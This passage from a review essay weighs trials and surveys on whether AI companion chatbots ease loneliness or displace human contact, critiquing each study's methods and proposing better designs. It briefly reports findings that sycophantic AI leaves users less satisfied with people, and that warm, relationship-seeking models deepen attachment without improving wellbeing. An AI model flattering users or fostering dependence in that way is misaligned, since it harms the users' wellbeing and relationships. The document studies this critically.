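That analysis is suggestive, but it can't establish the cause. Participants rated their loneliness and their sense of being heard at the same time, so those who had cheered up for another reason may have given the chatbot higher ratings. The companion also differed from the assistant in its name, its friendliness and its on-screen status message, which was "Jessie is writing" instead of a notice that the system was processing a request.

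Asking people about loneliness before they talk to a chatbot might affect the result by making them think about it or guess what the researchers hope to find. To check, the team asked another 713 people only after the conversation. Those who talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who used the limited chatbot, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. So the earlier results didn't depend on the first questionnaire, though people could still have guessed the study's purpose from the one afterward.

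### A fellow student, a chatbot or a diary

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), a longer study from the University of British Columbia, directly compared a chatbot with a person. Li randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot that Li's team designed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. The rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

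Only the students who texted a peer were less lonely at the end. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that they improved by around 9%. Students who texted Sam were no less lonely than those who kept the diary. The trial had only about 100 students in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

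UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that, in the short run, students did have less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. Stein and colleagues found a similar pattern when people wrote about a favourite media character.

This trial comes close to isolating the effect of talking to an AI rather than a person, because both partners communicated by text. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students in both groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day. But the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory beforehand, which may have helped them trust each other. De Freitas also points out that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, students would have had to tell Sam again about things a human partner would remember, such as yesterday's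 exam.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than those of the human partners, so a lack of empathy doesn't explain its failure. But the students expressed far less empathy to Sam than to each other, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else. That would support the idea that reciprocity matters, but the trial didn't test it separately. Students with human partners might also sit next to them in a lecture, and a third of these students exchanged contact details at the end.

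### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika, a commercial companion, whereas Li's team built Sam for their experiment. They asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants submitted screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, so low use can't explain the results.

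Replika had no clear effect on loneliness or on social health, a measure of how satisfied people were with their relationships and sense of community. Word games are a demanding comparison because they also provide a pleasant daily routine. With groups of only 78 and 77 people, a difference of 0.2 or even 0.3 standard deviations could also easily have gone undetected. An effect that size would still be of interest because it is about as large as the momentary relief that De Freitas and colleagues found.

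After one week and again after two, Replika users agreed more strongly than the word-game players that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". They averaged about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the word-game players. The difference had disappeared by the third week. If chatting to Replika had reduced the wish for company, its users should have wanted company less than the word-game players did. The conversations may have reminded people of what they were missing, or the result may be due to chance, as the researchers compared the groups on several measures at several times.

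Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (correlations between 0.61 and 0.71), but they did not score higher on social health. Some people attributed a mind even to the word games, and in the first week they too reported a more positive effect on their social lives. Some of this may just be a tendency to give high ratings, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which users say a companion has improved their relationships.

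### Trials in which everyone used AI

Two large four-week trials compared different kinds of chatbot, and neither randomly assigned anyone to go without AI. They are useful for learning about voice, warmth and memory, but they can't show directly whether having a companion is better than not having one.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

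The assigned conditions made very little difference to loneliness. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who used voice ended about 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than those who used text, and people who discussed personal topics ended 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own topics. These differences are about 0.05 standard deviations or less. Text replies were empathetic more often than spoken ones, so here too the more empathetic version was no better at relieving loneliness.

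Even these small estimates don't isolate the effect of the assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked each day, which the assignment itself had changed. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Among people who talked for the same length of time, rather keen text users are therefore being compared with ordinary voice users, who may differ from them in other ways.

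A more widely repeated finding is that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier. They also socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for scores at the start of the study. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. A participant whose flatmate moved out in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result, and her score from the first day couldn't account for that. Heavy use may still do harm, but testing this would require assigning people to different amounts of use, such as five minutes or an hour a day.

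Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the four weeks. The study had no group that went without AI, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the AI could draw on earlier conversations.

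Warm versions did no more for people's social or emotional health than cold ones. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10) for social health, which combined loneliness and social ties, and zero (−0.05 to 0.05) for emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. These estimates are much more precise than those from the Replika trial, and they rule out all but a very small benefit of warmth over four weeks.

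Memory made no difference to health either. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Talking about feelings may not have harmed them, though, because after four weeks they were about as well off as another 1,506 people whom Kirk and colleagues recruited for only one conversation. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, but it is the closest this work comes to comparing regular use with almost none.

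Warm versions of the AI made people feel a little better right after a conversation, but their advantage over cold versions shrank with repeated use. On a 100-point scale, people rated warm versions 11 points more engaging at the first session and only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Warm versions also made people sadder about conversations ending and more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, so a person's wish to keep using a companion is poor evidence that it is helping them.

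### An app that sends people to other people

One longer trial did find a benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American college students either to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to wait. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities, some of which involve other people, such as paying someone a compliment.

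Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app (a standardised coefficient of −0.03 for the difference over time). Those students also gained a little more sense of belonging, and by the sixth week their positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher than the waiting group's. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ clearly between the groups.

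There is reason for caution because the loneliness result only just reached statistical significance in a study that tested many outcomes. Students given the new app may also have expected to improve, while those on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas, holds shares in it.

If the benefit is real, it may have come partly from other people. Cachia and colleagues suspect that students felt less lonely because Flourish encouraged activities such as expressing gratitude to someone. In that case the app supplemented human contact, and its success would be little evidence about the effects of an AI that a student talks to instead of going out. Students used Flourish for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, which left plenty of time for friends.

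By contrast, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that a much larger experiment found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. The four-week study, from the research network CESifo, included more than 12,000 French adults. If they were split into two equal groups, a study of this size could usually detect a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations. An effect that small would matter for public health if it affected millions of users, but no single user would notice it. How worrying the result is depends on the size of the effect and on what the comparison group was doing.

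### The trials side by side

The table lists the trials described above whose methods and results can be compared. Effects are in standard deviations unless the table gives another unit.

| Trial | People and duration | AI | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 adults analysed, 15 minutes | GPT-3 companion | A stranger, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell by 0.25 with the AI and 0.24 with a stranger |
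| De Freitas and colleagues, daily use | 676 adults, 7 days | GPT-4 companion with memory | Rating loneliness once a day | Fell by 0.20 during each conversation, with no build-up |
| De Freitas and colleagues, three chatbots | 1,381 adults, 15 minutes | GPT-4 companion | Formal assistant or limited chatbot | Fell by 0.38 more than with the assistant and 0.50 more than with the limited chatbot |
| Li | 296 students, 2 weeks | Sam, a supportive chatbot | Texting a peer or a one-sentence diary | Fell by about 9% with a peer; Sam did no better than the diary |
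| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults analysed, 21 days | Replika | Word games | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | ChatGPT by text or voice | Other versions of ChatGPT | 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with voice than text, on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Llama 3.1, warm versions | Cold versions | Social health 0.04 better, which could be chance |
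| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students, 6 weeks | Flourish | Waiting list | Fell slightly faster (coefficient −0.03) |

### Why do the results disagree?

Separating momentary loneliness from lasting loneliness resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points for two of her sixteen waking hours. Her average for the day falls by only 0.75 points, or about 0.03 standard deviations on the scale that De Freitas and colleagues used. None of the trials in the table could reliably detect so small a change in lasting loneliness. An AI companion could therefore relieve loneliness every evening without visibly changing the results of a questionnaire about life in general.

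This doesn't explain why texting a peer worked in the trial by Li. Those conversations were also short and by text, yet students were less lonely the day after the two weeks ended. Short telephone calls from strangers also reduced loneliness over four weeks in the Texas trial by Kahlon and colleagues. Brief human contact can apparently have an effect that chatbots haven't yet been shown to have. However, the Texas participants were older and often lived alone, and their comparison group received nothing.

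The comparison condition accounts for some of the remaining differences. AI companions seem most effective when compared with doing nothing, being on a waiting list or using a chatbot that can only do arithmetic. They seem less effective when compared with keeping a diary, playing a word game or interacting with a person. In their single-session experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found a large benefit or none, depending on which group they compared with the chatbot users. Critics who cite only the trial by Li and supporters who cite only the waiting-list trial are partly answering different questions. A chatbot may help someone who would otherwise do nothing but offer no extra benefit to someone who would otherwise do a crossword.

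How lonely people are at the start may matter too. None of the trials in the table recruited people because they were lonely. Petrova reports that most students in the trial by Li were not severely lonely, which left them little room to improve. That can't fully explain why Sam failed, since texting a peer helped students from the same group. But a very isolated person might respond differently. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that people who were lonelier beforehand got relief from the chatbot in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, though people who are unusually lonely at one moment also tend to feel better a little later whatever they do. Cachia and colleagues found no clear sign that students' mental health at the start changed how much they benefited.

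There is little research on more isolated groups. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials of chatbots and robots with 190 older people in total. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a very large benefit or serious harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 older people who lived alone with chronic pain. Loneliness fell significantly in those who followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant, but the other group also used a voice assistant. More generally, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* notes that randomised trials are more common for therapy chatbots than for companions, and a program that teaches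 techniques for managing depression may work for reasons unrelated to companionship.

A student's texting partner may also become a friend, and even the hope of that may make her less lonely. Whether this makes the comparison with a chatbot unfair depends on what the trial is meant to test. If it tests whether a text from a person helps more than the same text from a machine, the possible friendship is a confounder, and researchers should pair students with strangers in another country whom they'll never meet. But the friendship should count in a trial meant to help a university choose between offering lonely students a chatbot or a texting partner, because it is part of what the partner provides. Pairing students also helps two people at once, which a chatbot can't do.

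### Would voice and long memory change the results?

Most of these trials used systems that are old by late-2026 standards. The single-session experiment used GPT-3, and even the four-week trials used models from 2024. Newer companions sound more natural and can remember far more about their users, so some of the results may be out of date.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large improvement from voice or memory. Voice barely changed loneliness in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The chatbot that De Freitas and colleagues tested for a week could remember its users, but its benefits didn't build up. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants noticed the memory, rating it 84 out of 100 compared with 33 for versions without it, but their health was the same with or without it. Four weeks of short conversations is a weak test of long-term memory, though. An AI that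 remembers a user's divorce from two years ago and notices that the anniversary is coming up might make her feel known, but no trial has yet examined this.

Feeling heard is the benefit most likely to grow as models improve. Kirk and colleagues found that people's sense of being understood by the AI fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Users may have noticed that its sympathy was repetitive. A better model might avoid that, so the momentary relief would stay strong for longer. Newer systems could also be better at what Flourish tried to do, for example by remembering that someone used to sing and finding a choir that meets on her free evening. That could reduce her loneliness over months, though much of the benefit would come from the other singers.

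More sympathetic replies seem less likely to help with lasting loneliness, because Sam already offered more sympathy than the human partners and still did worse. If students benefited from caring for someone or from the chance of a real friendship, a better voice wouldn't provide either. It might convince users that the AI needs them, though. Researchers could test whether that belief is enough by giving two groups the same chatbot but having it ask only one group for help and advice.

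People might also use better systems more without becoming less lonely. Fang's participants talked longest to the expressive voice, and Kirk's participants wanted more AI companionship after a month with a warm model. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking behavior. By 2025, the typical model was close to the moderate level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. Longer studies, including year-long surveys and a trial in which people gave up AI assistants, are needed to test whether more use would reduce time with people.

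## Does using AI companions reduce contact with people over time?

Most trials of AI companions last a month or less, which is too short to see whether a friendship fades. A woman who skips one in four dinners with friends to talk to her AI instead may notice no difference after a month, but after two years her friends may have stopped inviting her.

### Displacement and stimulation

An AI companion could reduce human contact by taking up time that users would otherwise spend with other people. It could also make them want company less, or be so easy to talk to that talking to people starts to seem like hard work.

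The rival view, which media researchers call the stimulation hypothesis, is that companions build users' confidence and lead them to spend time with people again. A man who has kept to himself since his divorce might practise small talk with an AI, find that he can still do it, and accept an invitation he would otherwise have refused.

Both ideas are older than chatbots. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that people in Pittsburgh who used the internet more in their first year or two online talked less with their families and became slightly lonelier. When the researchers followed up with many of the same people later, most of the harm had disappeared, perhaps because more of their friends and relatives were online by then. That is only mildly reassuring about AI companions, because a chatbot doesn't put its user in touch with anyone, however many people use it.

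A third possibility is selection, in which people who already see little of others turn to AI, and using it doesn't change how much contact they have. The table shows what each account predicts.

| | Displacement | Stimulation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, compared with light users | See people less | See people more | See people less |
| Someone starts using a companion | Contact falls | Contact rises | No change |
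| Someone gives up a companion | Contact rises | Contact falls | No change |

A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish displacement (companions reduce human contact) from selection (people with less contact use companions more), because either would lead to heavy users seeing fewer people. Studies that follow users over time need a comparison group, because people were already talking to each other less before modern chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. Time with a companion may also replace something other than human contact, such as watching television, in which case users would see their friends as much as before.

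### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same adults four times over a year to see whether using AI companions reduces contact with people. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia took part and 979 completed all four surveys. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

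The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others, and with a broader measure of social connection.

On the single question about isolation, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On the broader measure of connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not clearly predict a later fall in connection.

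Elizabeth Dunn's explanation is that the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatting would hardly change, while feelings of isolation come and go. That is plausible, but a single question is also a noisy measure, and researchers who test several links are more likely to find one by chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

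Finding that chatbot use came before loneliness is stronger evidence than a one-off survey can provide, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness. A man who is slowly becoming estranged from his spouse might talk to a chatbot more in January and feel lonelier in May, and he might have felt just as lonely without the chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moves. These did not predict more chatbot use, which makes some explanations of this kind less likely, but questions about major events would have missed a gradual estrangement.

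More importantly for displacement, neither measure tracks how much time people spent with others. Chatbot use could make people feel more isolated without reducing that time, for instance by reminding them of what they lack. Results from the randomised Replika trial hinted at this, since its users briefly wanted company more than people who played word games did. Folk and Dunn's results are therefore evidence against the idea that chatbots usually make people less lonely over a year, but weaker evidence that chatbots replace contact with people.

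### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers conclude that AI companionship may lower wellbeing by displacing human contact.

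They reached this conclusion through mediation analysis, which splits an association into steps. The first step runs from engagement to in-person contact, where the association was −0.17. The second runs from contact to wellbeing, where one standard deviation more contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the steps gives the part of the association that passes through contact:

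−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

So if both steps are causal, a user whose engagement was one standard deviation higher would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact. Wellbeing was the average of six answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and judging by the spread of those answers, the difference is about 0.03 points. Average wellbeing would fall by that much if one user in five answered one of the six questions one step lower.

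The effect could be larger than this. The researchers measured contact with a single question whose top category was "more than 3 hours per day". Someone whose time with people fell from seven hours to four would have given the same answer both times. Crude measures usually make associations look weaker than they are. If both steps were twice as strong as measured, their product would be four times as large, about −0.10. The average effect can also be small even if a few people stop seeing their friends altogether.

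Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that reduced contact "mainly" explains the link between chatbot engagement and lower wellbeing. The total association for intensity of use was about −0.08, and reduced contact accounted for only −0.02 of it. The remaining −0.06 was no longer statistically significant, but still more than twice as large as the part that contact explained. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, contact explained only about a sixth of the association.

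#### Why a year of follow-up doesn't settle the direction

The study lasted a year, but the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey. They measured the engagement and wellbeing that they linked to it in that same survey, so the mediation analysis doesn't show which changed first. The association of −0.17 between engagement and contact could arise because chatbots kept people at home or because people who were stuck at home turned to chatbots.

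For example, a recent move to a new city could leave a user with less company, more time for Character.AI and lower wellbeing. If the first survey had asked about contact with other people, the researchers could at least have checked whether heavy chatbot users later lost contact.

Zhang and colleagues did measure engagement and wellbeing in both surveys. Once they accounted for engagement at the second survey, engagement at the first had no clear direct link with later wellbeing (−0.03). They also estimated how strongly engagement at dates between the surveys would have been linked with later wellbeing. The estimated link was weaker for dates closer to the first survey. A harm that appears quickly and then fades would produce this pattern, but so would unhappiness that leads people to use chatbots more.

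Dropout adds further doubt, since 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of them had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and may have had no reason to avoid the second survey in particular. But at the start, those who returned had lower wellbeing, used chatbots less intensively, and were more likely to be single than those who didn't return. The researchers used a statistical model of who came back to adjust for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for things they never measured, such as whether a user had made new friends and lost interest in online surveys.

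Another 108 people returned but had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their engagement as zero. Leaving them out made little difference to the main results. It would be useful to know why they stopped, because quitting after finding a boyfriend would suggest something different from quitting out of boredom.

The study provides firmer evidence about how use develops. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for whether companionship was initially their main reason for using it. Among those who kept using chatbots, the number who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217. So people who start with other uses can come to use chatbots for companionship, and a study that recruits only those who wanted a companion from the beginning will miss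 them.

### Two weeks without AI

Randomly assigning people to give up AI avoids the problem that those who choose to use it may already differ from those who don't. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

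The comparison group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of experiment. This should make people in the two-week group less likely to report benefits just because they think the researchers expect them.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower |
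| Frequency of in-person interactions | 0.18 higher |
| Feeling of social support | 0.10 higher |
| Daily time spent socialising | 0.13 higher (could be chance) |
| Mood and general psychological wellbeing | No clear difference |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | 0.16 lower |

A difference of 0.10 means that the average person in the two-week group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group, assuming the groups started out equal. The gap in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks, and people who gave up AI did not work noticeably longer or shorter hours.

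This is the best evidence so far that AI use can reduce contact with people. Although participants saw more people and felt less lonely, they were no happier. Two weeks may be too short for general wellbeing to change, or the extra contact may have been pleasant but not important enough to affect it.

#### Asking a person instead

Surprisingly, most participants weren't using AI for company. For 84%, productivity was the most frequent use, and a fifth said they had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

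Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces contact partly by answering questions that people would otherwise ask each other. Some participants said they had previously asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. A man who rings his mother to ask how long to roast a chicken also hears about her knee and his cousin's new job, and she gets to be useful. If he asks ChatGPT instead, he loses that reason to ring. Most people wouldn't call this AI companionship, and he and his mother may not notice that they are talking less.

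There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Only 8% of the written answers from the two-week group explicitly mentioned turning to people for things participants would have asked an AI. Another 19% described seeking out interaction in general, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% described little or no change in participants' social lives. These shares are approximate because the researchers used software to group the answers.

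Compared with similar people in the one-day group, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they gave up ChatGPT, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not. This fits the idea that AI gradually takes over small requests. It fits less well with the idea that the problem is simply time spent on ChatGPT, since the heaviest users should then have benefited most.

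#### How far to trust the result

The loneliness result is statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.03). The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, and the effect they found was only 0.10. When a significant effect is that much smaller than an experiment was designed to detect, the true effect is often smaller still.

More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), probably because the two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the one-day group less than $6. Adjusting for the dropout gave similar estimates. About a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. Everyone also knew how long they had to abstain, which may have influenced their answers.

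The follow-up result is harder to interpret. Loneliness was still lower among those who had given up AI for two weeks, even two weeks after they could use it again, but about three in ten of the original participants didn't answer the follow-up survey. Those who had given up AI also said they were still using it less than the others, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference.

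#### Why it isn't a test of companions

Zhao and colleagues blocked all AI use, so they can't tell us what would happen if people gave up only the conversations they have for company. They also accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to an AI. Someone who gave up a companion she loved might feel lonelier for the first two weeks, even if she saw more of her friends a year later.

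Removing AI also doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect to introducing it, because people who suddenly lose a tool they rely on may ask their colleagues for help until they find another. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers who look for displacement only among people with AI girlfriends may miss much of it. Far more people use AI for recipes and emails, so even a tiny loss of contact per person could add up to a larger total loss.

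### Replika users on Reddit

Another way to study long-term effects is to compare what companion users wrote before and after they took up the app. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with public Reddit posts. The study was presented in 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The researchers identified people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then matched 1,984 of these users with people who had written similar posts beforehand. Some of the matched people went on to discuss ChatGPT and similar chatbots, some discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and some did not post about AI.

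The study used software trained on Reddit forums about loneliness and mental health to estimate how many posts expressed distress. Replika users' posts came to express more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of each of the three comparison groups. The share of posts that expressed loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more than in the other groups. In relative terms the difference looks much larger, between 63% and 106%, because few posts expressed loneliness to begin with.

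Replika users also wrote more about relationships, but some of those relationships may have been with Replika, so this isn't clear evidence of stimulation. The data don't show how often people met friends. The closest measure of contact was how often people replied to others on Reddit compared with starting their own posts. This measure fell for Replika users relative to people who discussed other chatbots or voice assistants, but not relative to people who didn't post about AI.

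Matching users on their earlier posts can't account for what happened just before they turned to Replika. One man the researchers interviewed had lost his girlfriend and gave a chatbot a celebrity persona that resembled her. Someone like him would probably have written sadder posts that year with or without a chatbot. People may also say things in a forum about companions that they wouldn't write in one about films.

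The timing is also a problem, because the researchers found users through posts written from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic role-play that February. Some people may have joined the forums because they were upset about the change. In that case, part of the distress that the study links to companion use would come from losing a companion.

Aalto University's press release, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, presents the study as one of the first causal examinations of long-term effects, but the paper says it "cannot establish a true causality". In the release, researcher Talayeh Aledavood said that companions raise "the perceived cost of human relationships" and that over time "people stop reaching out." That claim comes mainly from interviews with 18 users. One of them, a young woman with a partner, no longer saw the need for friends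 and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put people first but kept ending up in bed, chatting to the app.

An experiment offers some support for the idea that AI can make other people seem less rewarding. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied AI that often affirms whatever its users think. After three weeks of talking to it, people were less satisfied with their real-world interactions and almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Most people who could choose between styles of AI preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

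Lower satisfaction could lead people to see their friends less, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it does. A less agreeable AI might not have the same effect.

### When AI leads people back to others

The best evidence for stimulation comes from an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026), *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations*. Participants thought of a hard conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

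People who had practised with the chatbot rated the real conversation no differently from those who had not, despite a worry that the chatbot's encouragement would raise their hopes and leave them disappointed. Dunn thinks the main benefit of practising was working out how to begin.

In this randomised test, using AI made people more likely to talk to a person. But the AI acted as a coach for one conversation, which is often very different from being a companion someone talks to every night. The other person was presumably already in the participant's life, so the experiment doesn't show that AI helps people make friends. The comparison group did not prepare at all, so writing notes or rehearsing with a sister might have worked as well.

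Companion users describe similar benefits. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a man who had run out of things to say to a friend. He tried out topics on a fictional character who resembled her, and he said this helped him put his thoughts in order. Another interviewee's companion advised him to look for more people, but he had nobody to turn to.

The short trials don't show a strong effect in either direction. Guingrich and Graziano found no clear change in relationships after three weeks of Replika, and in the trial by Fang and colleagues, the type of chatbot people were assigned made no clear difference to how much they socialised. In the French experiment, people who talked to AI became lonelier. Fortune (2026) reports that the comparison group in that experiment went about their normal days.

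AI may both displace and stimulate human contact, depending on what people use it for. In the experiment on difficult conversations, the AI helped people do something they could finish only by talking to a person. When someone wants a recipe or an evening chat, the AI can provide it without another person. The same app can have both effects on one user, who might have a conversation with her boss that she would otherwise have avoided, then ask the app for a recipe instead of calling her mother.

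### What a decisive study would need

No study has yet randomly varied companion use for a year while measuring time with people. Researchers can't force anyone to keep a companion for that long, but they could recruit people who are interested but undecided and offer a random half of them free subscriptions. They would then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, regardless of who used the app, so that the result wouldn't depend on who chose to use it.

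Such a study would have to be large. As a rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 1,600 people per group. If only half of the people who receive the offer become regular users, and nobody in the other group does, the average difference shrinks to 0.05 and the study needs 6,400 people per group, before allowing for dropout.

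A second experiment could ask existing companion users to stop for several months while still using AI for work. This would separate the effects of companionship from those of practical tasks, which Zhao and colleagues could not do. They note that such experiments will become more necessary as fewer people remain who have never used AI. Results from the first few weeks should be given little weight, because they would partly reflect how much people missed the companion.

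Both experiments would need to measure contact at the start and at several later points, to show whether a change in use came before a change in contact, and whether wellbeing changed after that. Self-reports aren't enough, because someone who talks to an AI every night may misjudge how often she sees her friends. Short audio samples, like those Pfeifer analysed, could record how much participants talk to other people, if they agreed to carry a recorder.

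The study should include a comparison group given another activity, such as a new video game. If companion users saw less of their friends than that group did, the companion itself would be a more likely cause than screen time in general. The study should also recruit enough people with few friends to report their results separately, particularly since Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) links seeking emotional support from companions to lower wellbeing in this group.

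Finally, researchers should survey some of the users' friends and relatives. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from people to an AI, those people lose company too. Surveys of users alone could miss this loss, since a user might be content even if his brother wishes he still called.

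## Can an AI companion help people who have few human ties?

An AI companion can displace time with friends only if its user has friends to see. For a housebound widow whose children live abroad, an hour with an AI may replace an hour of television. AI companions have performed best in trials that compared them with doing nothing, and that may be the right comparison for someone like her.

### When the alternative is nobody

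Many people have no realistic way to get more company soon. A recently widowed man may lie awake at three in the morning and not want to wake his daughter. A woman with severe social anxiety may be unable to make the phone call that would start to end her isolation. Someone with dementia may ask the same question twenty times in an afternoon, which can exhaust even a loving husband but won't tire an AI companion. Critics are probably right that a good friend would help these people more, but they usually can't provide one.

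For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), Stanford researchers asked users of Character.AI how chatbots had affected their lives. One person who had lost someone close said using a chatbot felt like "getting a new friend." Another, who had trouble making friends and keeping conversations going, felt "happy and valued" when a chatbot replied quickly. A third said the chatbots weren't real connections but made it "easier to get through each day."

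People who use AI companions typically describe them positively. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of users described only positive effects, while 25% of non-users had only positive things to say about relationships with chatbots. One user said her chatbot "helps me remember what human contact is like."

Some people also report gains beyond comfort. Axios describes a study in which autistic adults practised conversations with the chatbot Noora and became better at responding with empathy to real people. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old in Maryland who installed a talking robot, ElliQ. She has since exercised more, remembered to take her ten medications and met new people.

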